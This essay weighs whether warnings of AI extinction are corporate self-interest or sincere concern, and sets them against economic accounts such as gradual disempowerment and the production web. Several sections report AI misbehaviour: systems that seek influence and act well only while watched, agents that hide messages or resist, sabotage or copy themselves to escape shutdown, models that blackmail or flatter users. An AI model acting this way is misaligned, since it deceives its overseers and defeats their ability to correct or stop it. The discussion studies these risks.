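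Critics on the left and right suspect that the companies want regulation for their own benefit. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, thinks the American giants are afraid of competition and would love to stop fighting each other and get protection from China. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, thinks letting AI developers decide how they are governed is a more immediate danger than the machines. From the right, Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big business doesn't need to capture these regulations because it created them. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes the libertarian case that fear of superintelligence is making the industry more concentrated and less transparent, whatever anyone intended.

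*Regulatory capture* happens when an agency that should restrain an industry ends up serving it. Rules can favor large firms because much of the cost of obeying them is fixed. Suppose every developer has to pay $20 million a year for a safety audit. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, and half the revenue of one that takes in $40 million. The larger company might welcome the audit even if it did nothing for safety.

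The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that rules often have two kinds of supporter. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban alcohol sales on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted the ban too because it removed their legal competition for the day. A company can be both at once. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, thinks the AI chief executives are roughly in this position. In his view, each sincerely believes that the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI and that the world would be better off if his own company won, but also stands to gain from winning.

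The dispute over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies frighten people to obtain strict rules. The bill would have required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) use it as an example of extinction talk shaping policy, since the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns about extinction risk, helped to draft it. But most of the large companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed it. Anthropic said, after amendments, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so small firms would have escaped the burden. The governor vetoed it.

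The charge is much stronger against Amodei's later proposal to limit how fast companies develop AI, since a limit would help to protect Anthropic's lead.

Companies can also gain influence over government without mentioning extinction. Legal Theory Blog's *Bietti & Bellon on Technological Capture* (2026) summarises a forthcoming article arguing that public bodies increasingly depend on technology companies for information and infrastructure, and that this dependence lets the companies shape the law.

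### Whose fear is it?

Other critics focus more on where the talk comes from than on what it achieves. Ball thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of super-clever men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so successfully that the men now believe it themselves. This resembles Ted Chiang's charge of projection, though Ball mostly criticizes journalists and politicians for not questioning the myth.

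Müller and Spielkamp blame Bostrom's kind of arithmetic about future lives. They argue that it looks neutral and rigorous but favours whatever can be counted over things that can't, such as a right to dignity. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* connects the existential-risk framing with wealthy parties in the global North, and points to places such as Kenya, where misinformation was a serious problem before chatbots existed.

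*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba 2025, online February 2026) is a wider critical essay on speculation about AI. Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, links the study of existential risk to science fiction, religious longing and the ambitions of the technology industry. He complains that the field's leading authors treat human interests as if they were all the same, which is a fair criticism of many discussions of "human values". He is less fair to Bostrom when he says there is no reason to expect software to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, because Bostrom claimed that it might seek control as a *means* to some other purpose.

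Bareis and his colleagues tried to review the literature systematically. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 and found 188 articles after removing duplicates, of which 81 dealt mainly with AI and existential risk. In these they found bold claims with little support, and very little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. This supports the view that the field neglects economics. It can't show that the field draws attention away from economics elsewhere, because the researchers selected only papers about existential risk.

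Their account of who holds this world-view also has a problem. They say that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen's 2023 manifesto lists "existential risk" among the ideas he considers enemies, and Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. Rich technologists disagree about extinction, so the fear of it can't simply be a belief they share.

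### Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers the critics by arguing that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the warnings would make an "incredibly dumb" corporate plot.

As evidence of what experts think, he cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. In an earlier round in 2023, the share giving at least 10% was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording. About 15% of the people invited to that round took part, and those who worry about the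 subject may have been more willing to answer.

These are personal judgments, as Müller and Spielkamp point out, and they predate the agents of 2026. But they are good evidence against the idea that the fear is confined to the companies. A smaller 2025 survey by Severin Field found that 78% of 111 AI experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, so most of the experts who were concerned evidently hadn't become so by reading Bostrom closely.

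Alexander also lists people who gave up jobs or money to warn the public. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computer science's highest prize for work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 and put the chance of disaster between 10% and 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which could have cost him $2 million in equity. Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with Hinton, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried, so anyone who attributes every opinion on AI risk to self-interest would have to explain his too.

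Alexander goes too far when he says that company staff are no more likely than outsiders to raise the alarm, because he has no comparable survey of the staff. Newport, in *anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people this is not okay*, quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic as saying that more senior employees are generally more concerned. This may be because they know more, or because a company founded on this fear hires and promotes people who share it.

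His evidence about the leaders is strong for Amodei. Amodei is on record debating the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he was already talking about an arms race in which developers let safety slip. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. As Hedley remembers it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win, so at least one executive evidently didn't see the danger as a useful sales pitch.

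Alexander's chronology rules out the idea that Amodei invented the fear to sell Claude, but a belief that predates a business can still be useful to it. The chronology is consistent with investors having selected for the belief unintentionally. If many people had strong opinions about AI in 2013, and investors later gave billions to the few whose opinions led them to build it, the industry's leaders would sincerely hold a convenient view without anyone having planned it.

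Frightening the public is a risky way to sell something. Lennard mentions that AI shares fell during the September scare, and Sanders responded to the scare with a bill that would outlaw the companies' most ambitious product. But this doesn't rule out a plot, because companies sometimes do foolish things. Share prices also fall for many reasons, and a few bad days are weak evidence of whether years of warnings helped Anthropic attract staff, customers and investors. The AI researcher David Krueger's position seems about right. According to openparliament.ca, he told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the publicity-stunt story was "demonstrably false", since the concerns go back decades, but that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

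Alexander's reply defeats the charge of conspiracy. It hardly touches Lennard, Ball and Seymour, who don't need one.

### Does reading about extinction make people care less about anything else?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short summaries about either AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various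 outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Ratings of its capacity to cause present harms, such as bias and misinformation, also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June rise was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

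One result in May went the other way, with people who had read about extinction thinking present harms would matter less. The drop was 0.42 points on a ten-point scale and narrowly missed significance after correction. The larger June study found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% range for June from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. Reading about extinction is therefore unlikely to distract people much from present harms, but it could still distract them a little. People in every group thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

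Lennard worries that newspapers print stories about extinction instead of stories about data centres. The experiments did not test this substitution, because the comparison group read no headlines and so the extinction headlines did not replace any others. Ratings taken straight after reading five headlines also cannot show what a senator's adviser works on, which research a foundation pays for or what an editor puts on the front page.

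Extinction may also be a poor way to get people's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) tested messages with 1,063 people and found that extinction was the least effective theme for mobilising the public in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. A cynic could reply that companies would want people to have a fear that moves nobody to act.

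It is unclear from polls how common the fear is. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But in a Quinnipiac University poll from September 2026, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI might one day threaten humanity's survival. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, and Coxon's resignation made that September an unusual month.

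### Laws, money and newspapers

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan makes the best attempt to show that talk of extinction has distracted lawmakers from present harms. He argues that President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and workers but kept its strongest obligations for very large future models, and that Britain set up a taskforce concerned with extreme risks. He also cites the EU's AI Act, which is a weaker example because, although it has a section on the risks of the most powerful models, much of it deals with present uses such as hiring, credit and policing. These measures show that governments have taken up extinction as a subject. To show that this distracted them, O'Sullivan would need to identify a worker protection that would otherwise have passed.

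The same difficulty affects the funding figures. AlgorithmWatch reports that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, and that a fellowship it funded placed an adviser with a senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. This is real influence, but donors who worry about extinction might otherwise have given the money to pandemic research or malaria nets rather than to people investigating data centres.

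In December 2023, Erich Grunewald, who is sympathetic to concern about existential risk, looked at AI policy, online searches and the funding of groups working on present harms. He found no sign that the rise of extinction talk had set them back. This is suggestive, though nobody can observe how much faster those groups would have grown without it. Lennard's own example supports his finding, because the movement against data centres grew during years of warnings about extinction.

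AI companies and their investors fund both sides of the argument. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman backed Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports safeguards. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups are themselves promoting the story that AI safety is a corporate trick, though he admits that the groups warning about AI are also well funded.

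### A Communist Party journal has the same fear

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay on the problems of governing AI worldwide. It warned that the most advanced models were beginning to slip out of human control and that an intelligence explosion might endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, knew of no stronger language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

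The *Qiushi* essay counts against the view that the fear exists only because it sells American products or expresses a Silicon Valley world-view, since *Qiushi* isn't preparing to sell shares in Anthropic and its writers don't have to please Californian donors. The essay is weaker evidence that the danger is real. China is behind in computing power and would gain if American companies slowed down, and a ruling party that wants to control technology has reasons to describe it as out of control. *Qiushi*'s writers also read the same research as everyone else, so their view isn't independent evidence.

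### The genetic fallacy

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the *genetic fallacy*. A roofer who says that a roof is about to leak would like to be paid to repair it, but he may still be right, and his claim can be checked by inspecting the roof.

A speaker's interests matter when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% came without a calculation that outsiders could check, so it is reasonable to ask how his job might have affected it. But anyone can check the steps of Bostrom's argument about why agents would seek resources, and they would be no better or worse if Bostrom had a financial stake in OpenAI.

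Readers can also use a company's interests to decide what to check first, starting with claims that would give it an advantage, such as that its rivals can't be trusted, or that everyone should slow down while it is ahead. A useful test is whether the company would support the same rule if it were in fifth place.

It also makes sense to compare a company's statements with its actions. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) called Amodei's proposals relatively toothless and found no real sign that Anthropic was slowing down. Two months later, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed some training. The cost of that delay to the company would be better evidence of its sincerity than further writing about extinction.

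## Can a risk be both existential and economic in origin?

A risk can be both existential and economic in origin, because "existential" describes how bad and how lasting an outcome is, while "economic" describes its cause. A company can be sincere about the dangers of AI and still help bring them about by selling a product that works. Several writers have described how competition and the pursuit of profit could end human control of the world without any AI system planning a takeover. They disagree about whether the result would be a collapse, a tyranny or a prosperous world that people no longer run.

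### What happens when nobody needs people?

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that humanity could lose its influence through small improvements in AI, even if AI systems never coordinated to seize power. They call this *gradual disempowerment*. It would happen mainly because machines became better value than people at almost everything, including work, decision-making, art and companionship.

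The argument starts from the premise that states and markets serve people partly because people are useful to them. Firms need workers and have to pay them, and other firms then make what those workers want to buy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a population that refuses to cooperate can bring a government down. Britain introduced school meals for poor children in 1906 partly because the state expected to need those children. Doctors had found many Boer War volunteers unfit to fight, and the resulting alarm helped bring in the meals.

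AI would weaken this dependence. A firm that runs on machines doesn't have to attract workers. A government that can tax such firms doesn't have to worry much about wages, and one with automated police and weapons doesn't have to wonder whether its soldiers will obey.

Culture would change as well. An idea that made its believers unable to feed themselves used to die out, because only living people could pass it on. If AI systems write most of the songs, news and political arguments, a harmful idea can spread without healthy human believers.

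These changes would reinforce one another. Companies that have grown rich from automation can pay for lobbying and for media that praise automation. People who have learned to think of human judgment as slow and unreliable may vote for governments that automate more, and those governments may remove rules that protect jobs. This could happen without anyone wanting the final result, because each firm replaces its staff to save money, and a firm that refuses may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

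### Clinics and power lines

Suppose a government runs clinics that cost $10 billion a year and keep 500,000 people well enough to work. These people pay an average of $24,000 a year in tax, or $12 billion in total, so the clinics more than pay for themselves. AI then takes over most of the work, and their average tax falls to $6,000. They now bring in only $3 billion, so the clinics cost the treasury a net $7 billion a year, although they do the patients as much good as before. Meanwhile, $10 billion spent on power lines for data centres would bring in $12 billion in tax from AI companies.

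The finance minister may still want the clinics, and voters may insist on them. But the AI companies can threaten to move their computers abroad, and the government has to take the threat seriously because those companies supply most of its revenue. If the patients threatened a general strike, the treasury would have much less to lose than it once did.

These figures are invented, but real governments do depend heavily on pay for revenue. Butterick points out that the US federal government got 48% of it from income taxes in 2023 and another 36% from payroll taxes.

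The nearest real comparison is oil. Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Oman and the United Arab Emirates give their citizens generous benefits and tax them lightly. None of them is a democracy, though none was one before it had oil either. Butterick's better example is Venezuela, a stable democracy from 1958 until the 1990s. Hugo Chávez, who won the presidency in 1998, spent oil money on popular social programmes while he took control of the courts and put loyalists in charge of the national oil company. After the price of oil fell in 2014, his successor, Nicolás Maduro, set up a dictatorship.

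Norway found oil in the 1960s, has saved more than $2 trillion from it, and is still a robust democracy. So a country can receive enormous wealth from one industry without its citizens losing control of the government. But Norway has had an easier task than a country full of AI would, because oil gave the state another source of money without making workers unnecessary, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax.

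Butterick expects AI companies not only to pay tax but also to provide food, healthcare and transport directly, as employers did in nineteenth-century company towns. An American who insults the government keeps their unemployment benefit because the constitution protects free speech, but a company could cut off a critic under the terms of a private contract. Butterick also thinks people who depended on AI companies for basic needs would tend to side with the companies in a dispute with the government.

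Something similar happened with a mechanical tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California developed in the 1950s, an example Butterick takes from the political theorist Langdon Winner. The machine worked very well and would have passed a safety test, but only large growers could afford it. By 1973 the number of tomato growers in California had fallen from about 4,000 to about 600, and some 32,000 jobs had disappeared.

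### The left-wing case for worrying about extinction

Butterick worries about the extinction of "democratic possibility" and considers human extinction an esoteric subject. The journalist Garrison Lovely took human extinction seriously in the cover story of Jacobin's winter 2024 issue. He argued that a machine able to do any job would be employers' ideal worker, since it would need no wages or breaks and couldn't join a union. Companies therefore have a strong motive to build it quickly, and would have an even stronger motive to keep it running once it was making money. Lovely thought that if it became dangerous, shutting it down might be harder than shutting down the New York Stock Exchange.

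Left-wing friends had told Lovely that capitalism was the real misaligned superintelligence. He didn't find this reassuring, because if people have failed for centuries to make companies serve human ends, they have little reason to expect success with something more intelligent. He also feared that socialists who dismissed the subject would leave a handful of businessmen to decide what the technology was for.

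Some of those businessmen don't think human extinction would be so bad. Larry Page, who co-founded Google, has reportedly called efforts to prevent it "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said in 2023 that people should not resist being succeeded by AI. Someone who thinks extinction is only a marketing story has to explain why influential people have defended it as a good outcome.

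One reader objected that the Soviet Union and China had also pushed dangerous technology forward. Lovely replied that a government has to consider stability and popular support as well as growth, while a firm profits directly from cutting its wage bill and leaves most of the risk to everyone else. This is a reasonable argument that capitalism speeds up the development of dangerous technology, but it doesn't settle whether a slower government programme would be safer.

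Current Affairs argues that developers who think their product could wipe out humanity shouldn't make it. Readers who think extinction very unlikely can still accept this argument, because it rests on what the developers believe. One could object in the same way to a neighbour who keeps what he believes is a live bomb in his cellar, even if the bomb is probably a dud.

### Whimpers, bangs and production webs

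AI safety researchers had arrived at similar scenarios from the technical side. In 2019 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described two ways AI might go badly wrong without any one machine taking over the world.

In the first, developers can train a system to do anything they can score, but many of the things people care about are hard to score. A police force that wants less crime might train its AI to reduce reported crime. Discouraging people from reporting crimes is easier than preventing crime, and a more capable system will be better at finding easy ways to improve the figure. An investor's AI might likewise increase the investor's wealth on paper but not their real control over anything. Across a whole economy, this would produce excellent statistics while people gradually lost the ability to tell what was going on or to change it, an outcome Christiano called "going out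 with a whimper".

In the second, training produces some systems that seek influence, because a system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well while people are watching. Society comes to rely on many of these systems. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster causes several to fail at once, and those failures set off others until people can't recover control. Christiano called this "going out with a bang". It can happen without the systems having agreed on a plan.

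Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described a scenario called the *production web* in 2021. Companies use AI first to help their managers and then to replace them. Automated companies can negotiate and trade with one another much faster than companies with human managers, so they take most of the business. Their owners are delighted at first, but the companies now mostly supply each other, and people can no longer follow what they do. Factories that don't need farmland, drinking water or oxygen gradually use these up or spoil them, until people can't survive.

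Critch emphasised that this story does not depend on any particular company. If one company's board refuses to automate its management, a competitor takes its customers and the web forms anyway. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model face similar competitive pressure, but their race ends when one of them builds a powerful AI, whereas the competition Critch describes is most dangerous after that.

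Agentic misalignment matters more to Christiano's stories than to Critch's. The influence-seeking systems in Christiano's second scenario resemble an agent that hides a message about its replacement. In Critch's production web, every system could do what its company asked. The harm comes from what the companies do to one another's surroundings, which is a familiar problem in economics. A fishing fleet can empty the sea in the same way, even though every captain wants there to be fish next year.

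### Many small failures

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) names the two kinds of path. A *decisive* risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking over, that causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An *accumulative* risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually make society less able to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. The philosopher Toby Ord holds that a true existential catastrophe is by its nature "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh thinks this view overlooks the slower path.

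In her example, set in 2040, AI has destroyed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to believe anything. Governments watch everybody, and household devices have many security flaws. People manage despite all this. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents, and financial markets, already unstable, crash. People who no longer trust officials or the news won't cooperate with the repairs, riots spread, and desperate governments start wars.

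The collapse Kasirzadeh describes differs from gradual disempowerment, in which society might keep running smoothly. Both begin with lost jobs and weakened governments, but resilience would prevent only the collapse, because a society that can survive blackouts could still hand every important decision to machines.

The obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed many times without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now far more interconnected, citing Covid-19, which began in one region and disrupted lives and supply chains everywhere. This is good evidence that a disaster can become global, but poor evidence that it would be permanent, because the world economy recovered from Covid fairly quickly, partly thanks to vaccines that scientists in several countries had developed together. The scenario would need a further reason why the survivors couldn't rebuild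 over the following centuries.

### Does it matter who is in control?

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them. A person could supply both abilities. Suppose an intelligence agency has a system that is superhuman at hacking and persuasion but has no goals of its own. The agency's officers decide which rival to weaken and when to stay hidden, and the system does the hacking and persuasion. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, had no goals either. People chose its target and spent years preparing the attack.

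A catastrophe of this kind could come sooner than one that requires a machine with its own plans, and researchers who examined the model for secret goals would find none. But it might be easier to prevent, because conspirators leave evidence when they send messages and move money, and a small group can direct only so many systems at once. Although the victims would be no better off, the result would count as misuse rather than agentic misalignment.

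The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give to whoever or whatever used it. He worries about "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and easily made technologies that could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows of one today, but a system that understands biology well enough to cure diseases will probably also understand how to make them worse.

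His example of someone who might use a recipe for ruin is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. Its leaders first predicted the end of the world, then tried to cause it. Police found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed only dozens, largely because it carried them out badly, and superintelligence could give a similar group the competence it lacked.

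Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one person in 100 million wants to destroy the world and can get hold of an AI without safeguards. That is about 80 people worldwide. If each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰, or nearly 8% a year, even if everybody else's AI is perfectly aligned.

Nielsen believes, and very much hopes he is wrong, that many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something like it more likely. He calls alignment work "market-supplied safety" because companies will pay for it even when no law requires it. Human feedback made chatbots polite enough to sell, which contributed to ChatGPT's success and the race that followed. Anthropic's training against blackmail also fits his description. The market supplies much less of the safety that no customer buys, such as stopping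 dangerous techniques from spreading.

That conclusion depends on how much alignment research speeds up AI compared with how much danger it removes, and nobody has measured either. Defenders could also use aligned AI to design vaccines, screen orders for synthetic DNA and find groups like Aum Shinrikyo. Nielsen accepts that societies have coped with most new technologies by fixing problems as they appeared, but he doubts they could do so fast enough if a million artificial scientists were at work. His argument is strongest against people who assume that an AI system must be safe if humans control it.

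### Couldn't people just stop it?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes whose author likes much of the theory but doubts its conclusion, contains many of the best objections to gradual disempowerment. People who lose their wages don't necessarily lose their income. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the humans who own the machines. If they do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. Human customers would also still decide which films and songs succeed, whoever made them.

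The same notes point out that a few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. They would have every reason to stop a process that was about to take away their power, and if alignment had succeeded, they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them. A slow process would also give everyone more time to react than a coup would. The notes put the chance that all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI at about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is a guess, but the reasoning is sound. Wages would disappear long before ownership did, so the more likely result is that a few people end up with almost everything.

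Retired people are another difficulty for the theory. Rich democracies spend large sums on pensioners, whose labour they don't need. They do so because pensioners vote, their children don't want them to starve, and most people think it is right. A supporter of the theory can answer that workers pay for those pensions and expect to need one themselves. Still, it is too simple to say that states look after only the people they can use.

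The objection about ownership is weaker than it looks, because ownership depends on a state that enforces it. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but someone living on shares in a world without jobs would have no other income if a government confiscated the shares or a company found a way to dilute them.

People can also keep formal power after losing real control. The British tax authority collects money in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. Perhaps people will one day own the economy only in the sense that Charles III owns the revenue. But this example also supports the other side, because the way English kings lost their power looks more like a takeover than a gradual drift. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688.

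Giving everybody an AI adviser that serves their interests would help, though probably not enough. The rich could afford better advisers. Governments would also have to decide whom their AI systems obeyed. A system loyal to the president personally would make a dictatorship easier, while one loyal to the institution might leave officials with little to do except approve what it wrote. Leaders who see the danger may still fail to agree on how to share the burden of avoiding it, especially if each expects to be rich and powerful for life.

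*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to strengthen the theory, and its author found the result more convincing than expected. The scenario has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and AI systems that don't seek power but flatter their users and play down long-term risks. People who profit from these systems come to believe that it is fine for AI to spend resources on its own ends, and people who refuse to use them fall behind. The loss of control depends both on AI that is somewhat misaligned and on markets that reward people for not noticing, so neither a technical nor an economic account would explain it alone.

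### Is "existential" the right word?

Some of these writers arguably stretch the term "existential risk." Nielsen acknowledges that he uses "xrisk" as shorthand for events that might "only" kill hundreds of millions of people. Butterick applies the word "extinction" to a form of government. If every lasting injustice is existential, so is nearly every political cause, and the word no longer helps anyone decide what to work on first.

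Bostrom's definition of existential risk is broad, since his class of flawed realizations includes rich and technically advanced futures that have gone wrong. But the harm must be permanent, and bad governments usually end. Portuguese army officers overthrew a dictatorship in 1974. A strike by Polish shipyard workers in 1980 began a movement that was in government by 1989.

In both cases the regime had needed the people who turned against it. A regime with an automated army and automated shipyards wouldn't depend on officers who could rebel or workers who could strike. The best reason to call gradual disempowerment existential is therefore that AI might remove the means by which people have escaped bad governments. Anyone who calls a future of extreme inequality existential should have to explain why nobody could ever undo it.

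Ord's more modest term, *existential risk factor*, suits many of these cases. It means something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself, such as a war between great powers. Mass unemployment, propaganda and distrust of officials fit this description well. Kasirzadeh could accept the term without giving up much, because her main complaint is that experts study social harms and existential risks separately. People who use the term can also still worry about unemployment for its own sake.

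### How could anyone tell the difference?

The years before a sudden takeover might look much like a gradual loss of human influence, since companies would be handing more and more work to machines in either case. A fall in wages as a share of national income wouldn't show which was happening, because ordinary automation could cause that too. The two accounts differ more about how the machines behave and who gets their way.

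| | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Power in a few hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI agents do beforehand | Some hide their abilities or prepare in secret | Most do roughly what their operators ask | Most obey a small group of people |
| Who gets their way | People in general, until very late | Fewer people each year, and in the end not even the owners | Owners and senior officials |
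| What happens when someone tries to withdraw the AI | The agents resist or sabotage the attempt | The agents comply, but going without them costs too much | It works if the people in charge want it |

The last row suggests an experiment people could run now. A hospital group or a tax office could practise working without its AI systems for a week each year, and record what the exercise cost and whether any agent interfered. An agent copying itself elsewhere to avoid the shutdown would be evidence for the traditional fear. If no agent interfered but the exercise became more expensive every year until managers cancelled it, that would support Kulveit and colleagues.

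The evidence so far is thin. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026, so the people in charge could still withdraw at least that part of their AI when they wanted to. But pausing research is much easier than switching off systems that run payrolls or power stations.

A clever agent might also cooperate in every exercise while it waited for a better opportunity, so good behaviour in exercises can't rule out a takeover. Researchers would have to examine the models' internals too, as they did when they suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. The economic accounts are easier to check in this respect, because a government's dependence on AI companies appears in its budget, which doesn't change when someone inspects it.

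## What does each framing leave out, and what would each have us do?

Researchers who fear a takeover look inside models for hidden intentions, while people who fear a slow loss of influence look at budgets and ownership. Few do both, which Entman's account of framing helps explain. People who have settled on one cause of a problem tend to stop looking for others. What each group overlooks matters most when governments choose remedies, because several popular proposals would reduce one danger and increase another.

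### Whose potential counts?

Suppose two plans for building AI each carry a 2% risk of existential catastrophe. Under one plan, a few thousand shareholders receive nearly all the gains, and under the other, everybody gets a share. Someone who judged plans only by their existential risk would have no reason to prefer either. Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, fairness could count, but only as a tie-breaker.

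In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods (2021) complain that nobody in the field of existential risk discusses what "existential" means. For philosophers such as Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon, existence always belonged to someone in particular, with a body, a place in society and a need for other people. On this view, risk is already very unequal, because societies treat some bodies as more expendable than others. Schuster and Woods think reducing existential risk makes sense only if we do it by confronting concrete forms of suffering, such as colonialism, racism and economic oppression.

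The complaint about the word "existential" is weak, since Bostrom defined his term at length and didn't mean what Beauvoir meant. Their criticism of his idea of humanity's "potential" is better. They point out that Bostrom treats death as a problem to be solved by becoming posthuman. In existential philosophy, people make their lives meaningful partly because those lives are fragile and will end. Some people hope for a future of ordinary human lives, decently shared, which Bostrom may class as permanent stagnation.

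Schuster and Woods would prefer better ways of caring for one another and new forms of democracy. They contrast this with a proposal by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu to improve people's morals, especially men's, by biological means. They also argue that care, along with technology that helps people live together, has made recent catastrophes such as Covid-19 survivable.

Bostrom had already answered this last point in 2002, when he argued that humanity can't handle existential risks by trial and error. People who survived Covid could look after the sick and prepare better for the next pandemic, but extinction would leave no one to learn from it. Schuster and Woods admit that existential philosophy won't stop catastrophes by itself. On war, they want people across the planet to decide collectively, perhaps through a kind of planetary government. This is surprisingly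 close to the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, though such a government could also become the inescapable tyranny that Bostrom's definition includes.

### Who decides?

Imran, Lulla and Sappington (2025), in *The Subject of Emergent Misalignment in Superintelligence*, make a related complaint about *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast from April 2025 in which companies automate AI research and soon reach superintelligence. They think such forecasts offer a choice between fast and slow development, or between collapse and transcendence, but leave out the people who would have to live with the result, and they ask who decides the terms of human survival.

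In *AI 2027*, a small committee of executives and officials decides whether to slow AI development, so the complaint describes the plot accurately. But the forecasters were predicting this, not recommending it, and they warned that the committee's members could end up ruling everyone.

Imran and colleagues also suggest that AI models have something like an unconscious, which shows when the models deceive people or behave differently under evaluation. They don't mean that models have an inner life. The idea seems to add little, because it doesn't suggest a new experiment or a way to change the behaviour. They are right that technical diagnosis can't explain misalignment completely, since it can't settle whose aims a model should serve. But Anthropic did explain most of the blackmail that way, and then removed it.

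Writers on existential risk have considered whose values should count. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. He later decided this was far too ambitious for a first attempt, because nobody knows how to reliably give a machine even a much simpler goal. Toby Ord suggested in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity should make itself safe first, then spend a long time reflecting on what to do with its future.

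Both men put off the question, which is reasonable if nobody can yet reliably give an AI any values. But companies are already choosing their models' values, as Anthropic did when it trained its models not to blackmail. Whoever kept the peace during Ord's period of reflection would also have a lot of influence over its outcome.

A more practical problem with the existential-risk framing is that it leaves out people who are losing something now. In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). Many of these voters were defending their own towns, and a campaign only about extinction has little to offer them. Yet they may slow the industry more than two decades of writing about superintelligence has.

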